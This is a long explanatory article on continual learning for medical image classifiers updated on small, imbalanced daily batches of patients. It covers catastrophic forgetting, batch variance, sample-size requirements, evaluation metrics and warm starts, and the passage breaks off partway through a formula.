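# Continual learning from small, imbalanced batches of clinical data: how adaptive medical models fail and what evidence they need

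## What it means for a clinical model to learn from small batches

Continual learning, also called incremental or lifelong learning, is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that keep learning from new data after their initial training. In medicine, the new data come from patients and tend to arrive a few cases at a time. Suppose a hospital wants a program to sort chest X-rays into three groups: fluid around the lung (an effusion), a mass, and no finding. The hospital has no archive of labelled images. Its radiologists label 20 X-rays a day as they work, and each evening the hospital trains the program on that day's 20.

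Naim, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Sequential Learning for Medical Image Classification*, simulated this arrangement. They took 2,100 X-rays of each of three kinds from a public collection, kept a fifth for testing, and gave a neural network 20 training images per simulated day. At the start the network was right about 32% of the time, no better than guessing. By day 100 it had reached about 60%, and over the remaining 120 days it fluctuated between 60% and 68%. A second network, which started with 1,000 images and then got 20 a day for 170 days, ended in the same range after seeing the same total of about 4,400 images.

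The arrangement works to some extent, but the simulation was easier than a hospital setting would be. The three groups were equally common, the images came from a shuffled collection, and the experimenters had about 1,260 labelled images for testing, which a hospital with no archive does not have.

### How a day's cases change the model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and an image classifier typically has millions of them. For each X-ray the calculation gives a probability for every diagnosis. Training compares those probabilities with the radiologist's label and boils the mismatch down to one number, the loss. If the label is effusion and the network gave effusion a probability of 0.9, the loss is small; at 0.1 it is large. Gradient descent is the procedure for making it smaller. It finds, for every parameter, how the loss would change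 if that parameter went up slightly (this list of slopes is the gradient), and then moves each parameter a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and Naim and colleagues used 0.001 for the chest X-rays. They trained for five epochs, or full passes through the training cases, on each day's 20 cases. Each day's training started from the previous day's final parameters, a practice known as a warm start.

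In a hospital, a "batch" is the group of newly labelled patients that reaches the model at one time, here 20 a day. Programmers often use the same word for the examples used in one step of gradient descent, which are more clearly called a mini-batch. The batch size depends on how many patients came in, while the mini-batch size is a software setting. Naim and colleagues use the terms the other way round. They call the day's images "mini-batches", and they list the software setting as "batch size", which is 64 for the chest X-ray experiment. Since 64 is more than 20, a whole day's images fit into one step, and five epochs take five steps. After that, the model no longer learns directly from those 20 patients.

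The hospital's classifier is an adaptive model because new data keep changing its parameters after its first release. A model that compares new patients with a growing store of past examples is also adaptive, even if its parameters don't change. A locked model's parameters do not change in use, so it gives the same X-ray the same answer in March as in January. This difference matters to both regulators and doctors. Pretraining is any training done before the batches begin. Ideally, it uses a curated pretraining set, which is a large, checked and representative dataset. The 1,000 X-rays used to pretrain the second network are a small substitute for such a set.

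### Why hospitals want models that update

A locked model can go out of date. Qazi, Hashmi and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*, a survey of 67 studies, list causes such as a new centre joining with its own equipment, a scanner degrading or being replaced, and the patients gradually getting older. Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Continual learning in medical image analysis*, classify such changes as kinds of drift. In covariate drift the inputs change, as when a pathology laboratory switches stains. In label drift the mix of diagnoses changes. In concept drift the same input comes to mean something different, as when new findings changed what doctors took to be a sign of COVID-19 on a chest X-ray.

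Qazi and colleagues cite Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease as a case where this went badly. The system did well on stored data, but its performance dropped sharply in use. The example doesn't quite fit, because the system did worse as soon as it was used in the clinic. The cause was presumably a mismatch between its training data and the clinic's patients, not gradual drift. If anything, the case supports training on local patients from the start.

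That is closer to the motive of the hospital with 20 X-rays a day. It has no good model yet, and each labelled case might improve the one it has. Naim and colleagues point out that collecting and labelling past images is expensive, which they think makes some commercial models unviable, whereas radiologists already look at a variety of cases every day. Privacy rules restrict buying or pooling other hospitals' data, and they can also prevent a hospital from keeping its own. *Continual Learning of Longitudinal Health Records* (Armstrong and Clifton, 2021) gives the typical example of a hospital that updates its model every year on new records and is not allowed to keep those records for more than a year. Kumari and colleagues add that older data may be accessible only for a short time, or that the rules may forbid access altogether.

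The literature usually gives two further reasons for updating a model on new data alone, limited storage and limited computing power. Neither is very convincing at 20 cases a day. After 220 days the hospital has 4,400 images, and retraining a classifier on that many takes little computing power, even for the limited machines that Qazi and colleagues say hospitals have. A hospital that may lawfully keep its records could train on all of them every time, so when batches are small, hospitals have to use the harder method of training on new data alone mostly because of the rules on data.

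### Keeping the old while learning the new

Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss on the cases in that step and takes no account of any others. If the best parameters for today's cases differ from the best ones for last month's, training on today's will tend to undo some of last month's learning. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and the networks lost most of what they had learned from the first set after even a little training on the second. This result contradicted a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts, that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. A sharp loss of earlier ability caused by training on newer data is called catastrophic forgetting because people forget far less in comparable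 conditions.

The same networks learn both sets well when the examples are mixed together, so the cause is the order of the data rather than a lack of room in the network. For common findings, the problem should be somewhat milder in the hospital, because Tuesday's patients resemble Monday's much more than those early datasets resembled each other. This doesn't hold for rare findings. After a fortnight without a single mass, the network has in effect been training on a different dataset, one with no masses. Kumari and colleagues similarly warn that a model may specialise in frequent conditions at the expense of infrequent ones.

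Changing the parameters less reduces forgetting but also limits learning. With the learning rate at zero, the classifier is locked, so it neither forgets nor learns. With a very high rate, it models only today's 20 patients. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, and van de Ven and colleagues note that methods that reduce forgetting often make the network worse at learning new things.

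### Sensitivity, AUROC and calibration

When one outcome is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has lost anything. Suppose 10 patients in 100 have an effusion. The model flags 8 of those 10, so its sensitivity is 80%. It correctly clears 81 of the other 90, so its specificity is 90%. Its accuracy is 89%, which is lower than the 90% accuracy of a model that never flags anybody.

Armstrong and Clifton faced this problem with intensive-care records in which about 10% of patients died. They judged accuracy inappropriate and instead reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On that measure, the useful model above scores 85% and the model that never flags anyone scores 50%.

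Sensitivity depends on the score threshold the hospital uses to flag patients. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly picked patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. Suppose two patients with effusions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without effusions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with the effusion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

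Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 50 patients a 10% risk, about five should have the condition; if ten do, the predicted risk was half the observed frequency. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score in the AUROC example leaves the AUROC at 0.83 because the order of patients doesn't change, but a doctor who treats at a risk of 30% would no longer treat patients whose original scores were between 30% and 60%.

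### Four scenarios

Continual learning covers several problems, which differ in what changes from one batch to the next. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines eight scenarios, of which four are standard in medical work.

| Scenario | What changes | Chest X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-incremental | Only the patients | Tomorrow's 20 X-rays from the same department |
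| Domain-incremental | The source or look of the data; the diagnoses stay the same | A second hospital joins, with another make of scanner |
| Class-incremental | New diagnoses join the old, and the model must choose among them all | Collapsed lung becomes a fourth answer |
| Task-incremental | A separate question arrives, and the model always has the information which question it is to answer | The model also learns to grade wrist fractures |

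Most of the difficulty in the class-incremental and domain-incremental cases comes from the labels. In the task-incremental case, an engineer can build a separate network for each question, which van de Ven and colleagues observe avoids forgetting entirely. The class-incremental case does not allow this, because the model has to tell apart diagnoses that it never saw together. Scanner changes and hospital mergers produce the domain-incremental case. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* covers a clinical example, in which the same classes of blood cell come from different hospitals and from both blood and bone marrow.

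The hospital with 20 X-rays a day is an example of instance-incremental learning. If x is the image and y the diagnosis, every batch is a sample from the same distribution p(x, y). This is an idealisation, since any real department's data drift eventually, but it is a fair description over weeks or months.

It is not clear that the field counts instance-incremental learning as continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues define continual learning as learning from a stream whose distribution changes, which strictly excludes it. Qazi and colleagues recognise only task-, domain- and class-incremental learning. In October 2026, *Continual Learning without Continual Training* still listed the same three types, and it studied the domain- and class-incremental ones with clinical prediction in mind. In the review by Kumari and colleagues, 44.4% of medical imaging studies were domain-incremental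 and 32.1% were class-incremental. Task-incremental, mixed and instance-incremental studies made up the remaining 23.5%, and the review describes the instance-incremental type as rarely explored and the "least challenging" of all.

A hospital replaces a scanner every few years, but it sees new patients with the same diagnoses every day. Learning from these new patients is the most common clinical situation, yet it is among the least studied, mainly because researchers assume it is easy.

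There is some evidence that learning batch by batch is easy. In *CORe50*, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) filmed 50 household objects in a series of sessions and trained a network on eight of the sessions in turn, a setting they called "new instances". Continuing gradient descent on each new session came close to joint training, which trains on all the data collected so far and is the usual upper reference for continual methods. They attributed this to careful tuning and to the fact that every session refreshed the network's memory of every object. Their test was harder than the hospital's in one respect, because backgrounds and lighting changed between sessions. But each session held about 300 images of each object, some 15,000 in all, with the same number for every class, whereas a day of 20 X-rays may not contain one mass.

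Kumari and colleagues report that most instance-incremental medical studies deliberately kept the number of cases in each class similar from batch to batch, so label drift did not arise. *UniPrompt-CL* (2025) notes more broadly that most continual-learning methods were developed on benchmarks of everyday photographs, which lack the severe class imbalance of medical data. Armstrong and Clifton made much the same criticism in 2021. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) finds that direct evidence on continually updating foundation models, the large pretrained models that many newer medical systems adapt, still comes mostly from benchmark tasks in a set order, with little from clinics followed over time.

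The batches in the instance-incremental studies were also fairly large. One study of collapsed lung used four batches of 2,000 X-rays each. A study of Alzheimer's disease stages, based on motion-sensor data, used batches of 187 to 374 samples. The smallest batch size the review lists is 40, added to a starting set of 160 in a study on outlining brain tumours. Naim and colleagues used 20 samples a day. The three diagnoses were equally common in their collection as a whole, and the mix differed from day to day only by chance.

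## What a small random batch of patients contains

Naim and colleagues used an evenly mixed collection of X-rays, but a real radiology department sees mostly normal ones. Suppose that at the hospital with no archive, 70% of X-rays are normal, 25% show an effusion and 5% show a mass. A batch of 20 then contains, on average, 14 normal X-rays, five effusions and one mass, but only about 8% of batches have exactly that mix.

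### How many masses turn up

Suppose for now that patients arrive independently, each with a probability p of having a mass. The binomial formula gives the probability that a batch of n patients contains exactly k masses:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The two powers give the probability of one order, such as masses in the first k patients and none in the rest. The factorials count the possible orders. A batch with no masses has only one order, so its probability is 0.95^20, or 36%. A batch with one mass has 20 orders, because any of the 20 patients could have the mass.

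| Masses in the batch | Probability | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 15% or more |

In about 62% of batches, masses are either missing or at least twice as common as expected. The number of effusions varies proportionally less. Only 0.3% of batches have no effusions, and 93% have between two and eight.

The probability that three consecutive batches contain no mass is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Over 50 batches, the probability of at least one run of three without a mass is about 80%. Rarer findings are absent for much longer. If a diagnosis affects one patient in 200, ten consecutive batches have a 37% chance of containing no case.

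After 50 batches the hospital has seen 1,000 patients and about 50 masses, usually between 37 and 63, so the overall share is reasonably close to 5%. A model trained on all 1,000 patients together would get roughly the right mix, whereas a model trained on each day's batch alone gets a mix that varies widely from day to day.

### Noise in the gradient

The network's gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients from its 20 patients, which estimates the average over every patient the hospital might see. If single-patient gradients have variance σ², the average over n independent patients has variance σ²/n. The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes 80 patients instead of 20.

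The number of patients with a mass in a batch affects the slope of the loss. A classifier computes a raw score for each diagnosis before it produces probabilities. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the slope with respect to the mass score is the predicted probability of a mass, minus 1 if the patient has one. If a network gives every patient a 5% probability of a mass, which is right on average, each patient without a mass contributes +0.05 to the slope and each patient with one contributes −0.95. The average over a batch of 20 patients, k of whom have a mass, is therefore 0.05 − k/20.

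With one mass in the batch, the average slope is zero and the general level of the mass score correctly stays where it is. With no masses, the slope is +0.05, and because gradient descent moves downhill, the step lowers the score. With three masses, the slope is −0.10, and the step raises the score by twice as much. The standard deviation of the slope is 0.049, about as large as the true share of masses. Most batches therefore raise or lower the mass score of a network that was already correct.

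Learning what a mass looks like is harder still, because only the patients with masses show it. The variance of their part of the gradient depends on how many of them there are, not on the full batch of 20, and with only one such patient there is no averaging. If that patient also has a pacemaker, the training step also strengthens the model's link between pacemakers and masses. Training for five epochs on the same batch doesn't help, because it adds steps but no new patients.

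### Why real batches vary more than random draws

Patients don't arrive independently. Suppose the hospital runs a lung clinic on Mondays, when 17% of X-rays show a mass, and only 2% do on the other four working days. The weekly average is still 5%, but a batch from any one of those four days has a 67% chance of containing no mass. The chance that Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all lack one is 30%, compared with 4.6% if every patient independently had a 5% chance of a mass. The mix of findings also changes more slowly with the seasons, for example when winter pneumonia brings in more effusions. If one scanner serves the clinic and another serves the wards, a day's images may also look alike for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

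Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. For groups of m patients,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = number of patients / design effect

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. In the Monday example the share of masses has a variance of 0.0036 between days, and the total variance for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so ρ is about 0.076. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.076, or 2.4. For estimating how common masses are, a randomly chosen day's 20 patients are worth about eight independent ones.

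Labeling more patients each day does little about this, because the effective number of patients from one day cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 13. Spreading the same number of labels over more days works much better. Training on whole weeks removes almost all of the Monday clinic's effect because the clinic is predictable, but a new scanner or a bad influenza season is harder to plan around.

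Repeat images are another form of clustering. An inpatient with an effusion may have an X-ray every morning, and the images are nearly the same. Twenty X-rays from ten patients, two each, with a correlation of 0.8 between a patient's two images, have a design effect of 1.8 and carry about as much information as 11 X-rays from separate patients. The correlation is different for every quantity, and the gradient has millions of components, so these effective sample sizes are rough guides to the noise in the gradient.

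Problems with labels are often worse than clustering, because they can bias the data, and collecting more batches does not remove a bias. A radiologist can label an effusion the same day, but confirming a mass may take a CT scan and a biopsy some weeks later. If the hospital trains each evening on the cases with final labels, the masses are missing from their original batches and are added together later. If only patients who came back for follow-up get a label, the batches over-represent those whose first X-ray looked worrying. Radiologists may also disagree about whether a faint shadow is a mass or the X-ray is normal. When a batch is expected to contain one mass, a single false label can double the count. If one radiologist reads all of a day's images, that person's labeling habits affect the whole batch.

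### How many patients a model needs

Statisticians have worked out how many patients it takes to develop a clinical prediction model. Their calculations assume that the developer fits the model to all the patients at once, so the resulting numbers are best read as a minimum for a hospital that trains on one batch at a time.

The traditional rule for sample size was ten outcome events for each predictor parameter (each number the model has to estimate for its predictors). *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) replaced this rule with four criteria for yes-or-no outcomes. The sample must be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, keep the average error in predicted risks small, limit overfitting, and keep the model's apparent fit close to its fit in new patients. Each criterion gives a number of patients,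 and the largest of the four is the minimum sample size.

The criterion for limiting overfitting usually determines how many patients are needed. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its own patients, so its predictions for new ones are too extreme and must be shrunk towards the average. The criterion is met when there are enough patients to keep the necessary shrinkage to at most 10%. In a worked example by Riley and colleagues, pre-eclampsia affects 5% of pregnant women, which is the same as the share of masses. A model with 30 candidate parameters then requires at least 5,249 women, 263 of whom develop pre-eclampsia. The hospital would need 263 batches to reach that many patients.

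The hospital has three diagnoses, though. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model using multinomial logistic*, extended the criteria to such cases by treating every pair of outcomes as its own yes-or-no problem. For each pair, the number of patients is

n = Q / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

where Q is the number of candidate parameters, S is the target shrinkage factor of 0.9, and R² is a measure of how much of the outcome the model explains (the Cox–Snell version, whose maximum is below 1 for outcomes like these). When nobody knows R² in advance, Pate and colleagues suggest 15% of its maximum.

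Suppose the hospital summarises each X-ray in 20 measurements and fits a regression model to distinguish effusion from mass. The maximum R² is 0.59. If the model achieves 15% of that, or 0.089, the formula gives a required sample of 1,919 patients. Only 30% of the hospital's patients have either condition, so it must collect data from 6,397 patients in all.

| Pair of diagnoses | Patients to collect | Batches of 20 |
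|---|---|---|
| Normal and effusion | 1,739 | 87 |
| Normal and mass | 3,997 | 200 |
| Effusion and mass | 6,397 | 320 |

The number of batches needed depends heavily on the assumed R². Masses and effusions are visible on X-rays, so 15% of the maximum may be too pessimistic. At 50%, the hardest pair requires 84 batches instead of 320. Merging diagnoses, which Pate and colleagues recommend when it makes clinical sense, also reduces the number. A model that only separates normal from abnormal X-rays would need 80 batches even at 15%, but it could not tell a doctor which abnormality to look for.

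A neural network that learns directly from images has millions of parameters, and using that number in the formula would give an absurd answer. Riley and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning methods can need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. That evidence concerns models of measured predictors, not image networks, and pretraining may reduce the requirement. The simulation by Naim and colleagues is a more direct comparison. Their network had been trained on roughly 1,470 images of each kind by the end, and its accuracy never exceeded 68%. At one mass a day, the hospital would take four years to collect that many.

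These calculations rely on guesses made before any data arrive. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) showed how far off those guesses can be in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*. They put 20,413 intensive-care patients in random order and added them to the dataset 100 at a time. After each addition, they refitted a six-predictor logistic regression for acute kidney injury to all the patients so far. They also resampled those patients 200 times with replacement, refitting the model each time to see how much its predictions varied.

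The sample size calculated in advance was 342 patients, assuming an AUROC of 0.78. The actual AUROC was 0.67, and limiting overfitting required 1,100 patients. Stable risk estimates for individuals required about 1,800. With 100 patients, the 95% uncertainty interval around a person's risk was 36 percentage points wide on average, and with 1,000 it was still 12. About 310 of the 1,800 patients had kidney injury, and the hospital would need about 310 batches to see as many masses. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) found substantial uncertainty for individual patients even when the model came from a large dataset.

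A good average can also hide large differences between models built from different samples. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction*, used a synthetic dataset of women with pre-eclampsia, 68% of whom had an adverse outcome. They drew a small sample, built a model, tested it on 100,000 other women and repeated the process 1,000 times. They measured calibration by its slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. With 75 women per sample, lasso regression, which shrinks its predictions, had an average slope of 0.93, but 95% of the slopes ranged from −0.03 to 3.23, so some models were nearly useless and others far too cautious. With 456 women, the range was 0.73 to 1.45.

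The hospital gets only one sequence of patients, so it should care about this spread. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a sample size that reaches the target on average from one that reaches it with high probability, such as 80%. The second is larger, especially for models that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as deep neural networks. They also note that some of the variation comes from the fitting itself, such as a network's random starting parameters. More patients do not fully remove that part, though averaging several networks reduces it.

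Not all researchers agree that the regression formulas suit machine learning. Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, trained ensembles of decision trees on samples of many sizes from 13 large health datasets. The calculator they built from the results predicted the necessary sample size more accurately than the regression-based approach did. But they judged models by AUROC alone, and one of their targets was 85% of the AUROC that the full dataset allows. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, ordinary logistic regression on 75 women would have met that target on average, with an AUROC of 0.68 against a possible 0.76. Its average calibration slope was 0.45, so its predictions were far too extreme. A hospital could perhaps use the smaller sample to rank X-rays for reading, but not to give doctors a probability.

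Published imaging models mostly fall short of the regression criteria. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 116 studies from 2023 in radiomics, which builds models from numerical features of medical images. The median training set had 150 patients, and only 12 studies met all the criteria applied. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the review counted only the features in each final model, whereas the amount of overfitting depends on all the features the researchers tried, often hundreds.

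An update that changes fewer parameters can work with fewer patients. Riley and colleagues note that adjusting only a model's intercept, which moves everyone's predicted risk up or down together, requires only enough patients to estimate the overall risk. Their usual margin of error of five percentage points would require 73 patients, but for masses that margin would span 0% to 10%. Estimating the share of masses to within two percentage points takes 457 patients, or 23 batches.

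## What happens when a network is updated batch by batch

Each evening, an engineer at the hospital with 20 X-rays a day loads the parameters from the previous evening, trains on the new batch, saves the new parameters and discards the images. Some training methods, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients, and the engineer has to decide whether to load those or reset them. How much earlier learning survives depends mostly on the number and size of the training steps the engineer takes on each batch.

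### One step or a hundred

Suppose the engineer takes one step of gradient descent each evening. A developer who had all 4,400 images from the start would shuffle them, cut them into mini-batches of 20 and take one step on each. If patients arrive in random order, the hospital's 220 evening steps are the same calculation spread over 220 days, so its network forgets no more than any network does in its first epoch of ordinary training. But the developer would then reshuffle the images and reuse them, perhaps dozens of times, which the hospital can't do.

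Taking more steps on a batch lets the network learn more from it, but can also cause overfitting. Before the first step, the 20 patients have had no influence on the parameters, so the gradient is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient for all the hospital's patients. On later steps, the parameters have already been adjusted to fit this batch. After enough steps, the network is mostly fitting whatever sets these 20 patients apart, such as a pacemaker or a wrong label.

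A model with only one parameter shows how fast this happens. Let m be the model's estimate of the share of patients with a mass, and s the share in tonight's batch. If the loss is ½(m − s)², each step moves m towards s by a fraction η of the remaining distance, where η is the learning rate. After E steps,

new m = r × old m + (1 − r) × s, where r = (1 − η)^E

Here r is the part of the old estimate that survives the evening. In the long run, m has as much random error as a plain average over (1 + r)/(1 − r) batches. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a true share of 5%, the results are:

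| Steps per batch | Old estimate surviving each evening | Equivalent number of batches averaged | Typical error in the share of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 199 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 5 | 95% | 40 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 100 | 37% | 2 | 3.3 percentage points |

Three batches in a row without a mass would lower the estimate from 5% to 4.3% at five steps per batch, and to 0.2% at 100 steps. A single step per batch gives the steadiest estimate, but it is slow. Starting from zero, the estimate m would reach only 63% of the true share after 100 batches.

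An image network uses the same parameters to make predictions for every patient, so updating them to fit a pacemaker in tonight's batch also changes the predictions for last month's patients. Forgetting can therefore happen even when the patient population stays the same.

### Forgetting when every batch is alike

In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) isolated this kind of forgetting with CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They split the 50,000 training images into batches with equal numbers of every class and trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on one batch at a time, for 50 epochs each. Test accuracy was about 73% when all the images were in a single batch and about 45% when they were in batches of 1,000.

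The network learned enough from each batch but then forgot much of it. Lee and Storkey tracked its accuracy on the training images of the 5th, 20th and 40th batches. Right after training on a batch, the network classified all of its images correctly. A few batches later, its accuracy on those images had fallen to about the level of images it had never seen. The network still kept some general knowledge, since its test accuracy continued to rise as more batches came in.

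They also measured how much of the usual difficulty of continual learning comes from dividing up the data. The test used ten batches and a method that stores 2,000 old images. Accuracy was 74% with joint training, 63% when every batch contained all the classes, and 53% when each batch brought new classes. About half of the total drop in accuracy therefore came from dividing up the data rather than from changing which classes each batch contained. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that learning from recurring classes is easy. Lomonaco and Maltoni's good results with household objects don't contradict this finding, because their sessions were much larger and the drop in accuracy grows as batches shrink.

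The hospital would presumably lose less from any one batch. Lee and Storkey trained for 50 epochs on 1,000 images in mini-batches of 32, or about 1,600 steps, at a learning rate of 0.1. Naim and colleagues took five steps a day at a rate of 0.001. However, when Lee and Storkey varied the number of epochs, their chosen settings did as well as any other or better at every batch size they tried, and they suspect that a single epoch per batch teaches the network too little. Whether the same holds for 20 patients, perhaps one of whom has a mass, is an open question. Lee and Storkey found the same trend with batches drawn at random, without forcing the classes to balance, but every class was equally common in the collection as a whole, so no class was as scarce as masses are at the hospital.

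Test accuracy also dropped sharply at the start of most new batches and then partly recovered, a pattern called the stability gap. Lee and Storkey tentatively suggest that a network that has overfitted one batch has a high loss on the next, which produces large gradients and large, destructive steps. A hospital that takes only a few training steps per batch could save the model's parameters at the bottom of such a drop, although a low learning rate should make the drop shallower.

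A linear regression model can completely forget earlier batches. If a new batch is large enough to determine a unique best fit, training to convergence on it gives the same parameters whatever their starting values, so earlier batches have no influence on the result. Lee and Storkey contrast this with Bayesian linear regression, which carries forward a running summary of all past data and gives the same answer however the data are divided. The summary includes a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For 20 measurements the table has 400 entries, but for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion. A small regression model can therefore learn from batches without forgetting anything, while a large network has to use approximations.

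### Measuring what an update has lost

Researchers usually record a model's performance in a matrix. Let a(t, i) be the accuracy on test set i after training on batch t, and let T be the number of batches so far. The three common summaries are:

average performance = (1/T) × Σ a(T, i), summed over all test sets

backward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)], summed over i < T

forgetting = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [highest earlier a(t, i) − a(T, i)], summed over i < T

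Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on a test set with the accuracy just after the model trained on the matching batch. It is negative if later training did harm. Forgetting uses the best accuracy the model ever had on that test set before the final update. Suppose a network learns from three scanners in turn, with a separate test set for each:

| After training on | Test set A | Test set B | Test set C |
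|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| Scanner B | 84% | 82% | 62% |
| Scanner C | 70% | 74% | 84% |

The average performance is (70 + 74 + 84)/3, or 76%. Backward transfer is the average of 70 − 80 and 74 − 82, which is −9 percentage points. Forgetting is the average of 84 − 70 and 82 − 74, or 11 points. It is larger than the 9-point drop because training on scanner B raised the result for scanner A from 80% to 84%, and the network later lost that gain too.

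These summaries stop working when the same diagnoses keep coming back. If every batch comes from the same population, so does every test set, and all columns of the matrix measure the same quantity, apart from chance variation. Backward transfer is then the average change in overall accuracy since the earlier batches. If the model's overall accuracy is still improving, this average is positive even when the model is getting worse at recognizing a rare diagnosis.

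The hospital should therefore give each diagnosis its own column and use the same test patients every time. Imagine that it had 1,000 of them, of whom 700 were normal, 250 had an effusion and 50 had a mass, and that batches 51 to 53 contained no masses:

| After batch | Normal X-rays correct | Effusions correct | Masses correct | All patients correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 83.5% |
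| 53 | 93% | 74% | 30% | 85.1% |
| 60 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 84.7% |

Between batches 50 and 53, the network loses half of its ability to detect masses while its overall accuracy goes up. By batch 60 it has recovered most of the loss, and forgetting for masses, the highest earlier result minus the current one, is 60 − 50, or 10 percentage points. This measure tends to overstate the loss because it uses the highest of many earlier results, some of which were high by luck. Testing each version on the next day's patients instead would mix changes in the model with changes in the patients, and on 36% of days there would be no mass to test.

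### Three medical studies with recurring diagnoses

In *Feature Transformers* (2019), Ravishankar, Venkataramani and colleagues studied how to detect collapsed lung on chest X-rays. General Electric's patent on the same method, *System and method for using a deep learning network over time*, describes a test with 8,000 training X-rays, split into four batches of 2,000, and another 2,000 for validation. The test compared three ways of updating the network: training on the new batch alone, training on all the images so far, and the company's method, which stores intermediate calculations from old X-rays instead of the images. By the fourth batch, the company's method almost matched training on all the images, and the patent presents it as better than training on the new batch alone.

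This is a medical example of the same problem that Lee and Storkey found, since neither the diagnosis nor the source of the X-rays changed between batches. The patent is weak evidence of how large the problem is, because it describes the accuracy curves without giving their values and was written to promote the method. Its batches were also a hundred times larger than the hospital's.

In a 2022 study of tumour classification, Kaustaban and colleagues divided a public collection of colorectal tissue images into four batches, each containing all nine tissue classes. Kumari and colleagues describe this set-up as close to normal practice in digital pathology, where experts often label a dataset in several rounds. They cite the study for a general pattern in continual learning, in which joint training gives the highest average performance and training on the newest batch alone gives the lowest.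 Forgetting would be expected to produce that ordering, but the ordering alone doesn't show how much a network loses when the classes recur. Having all nine classes in every batch is also favourable, because no class is absent long enough for the network to forget it.

The smallest batches are in Bringas, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *CLADSI*, a study of 35 people with Alzheimer's disease who wore motion sensors for a week at a daycare centre. A network had to identify the stage of the disease from their movements. The experimenters divided the data in three different ways, and Kumari and colleagues give the sizes:

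| Number of batches | Samples per batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 374 | 86.9% |
| 3 | 249 | 86.5% |
| 4 | 187 | 84.4% |

All three rows use about 748 samples in total, so they differ mainly in batch size. Accuracy falls slightly as the batches get smaller, which fits the photograph experiments. But the 748 samples come from 35 people, about 21 each, and samples from one person resemble each other, so a difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be chance. If the same people also supplied the test samples, the network could score well partly by learning how each of them walks, which would not help in a hospital that sees new patients every day.

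### Warm starts when the old data are kept

A hospital that is allowed to keep its images can avoid forgetting by training on all of them at each update. It still has to choose whether to start from the previous model's parameters (a warm start) or from random ones (a fresh start). Intuitively, the warm start should be better, or at worst no different, because the previous model already handles most of the data.

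In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to convergence on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and then continued training on the full dataset. These networks performed worse than networks trained on the full dataset from random parameters. The second stage included all the data from the first, and both halves came from the same population, so neither forgetting nor drift explains the difference.

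| Model and training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Warm-started and freshly initialized ResNets fitted their training data equally well and differed only on new images. The difference was small on an easier task, classifying photographs of house numbers, where a ResNet trained with Adam scored 93.5% after a warm start and 93.6% after a fresh one. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images to the training data in batches of 1,000, the gap widened as the training set grew.

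The warm-start effect barely affected logistic regression because its loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. For the same reason, a regression model trained to convergence on a new batch alone completely forgets what it learned from earlier batches, provided the new batch is large enough to determine a unique solution. A model can therefore be immune to the warm-start effect and still be extremely prone to forgetting.

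What goes wrong in the networks is less clear. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so at first they produce small gradients while the new images produce much larger ones. Ash and Adams think this imbalance interferes with learning. Their remedy is to change every parameter before each new round of training:

starting parameter = λ × old parameter + a little random noise

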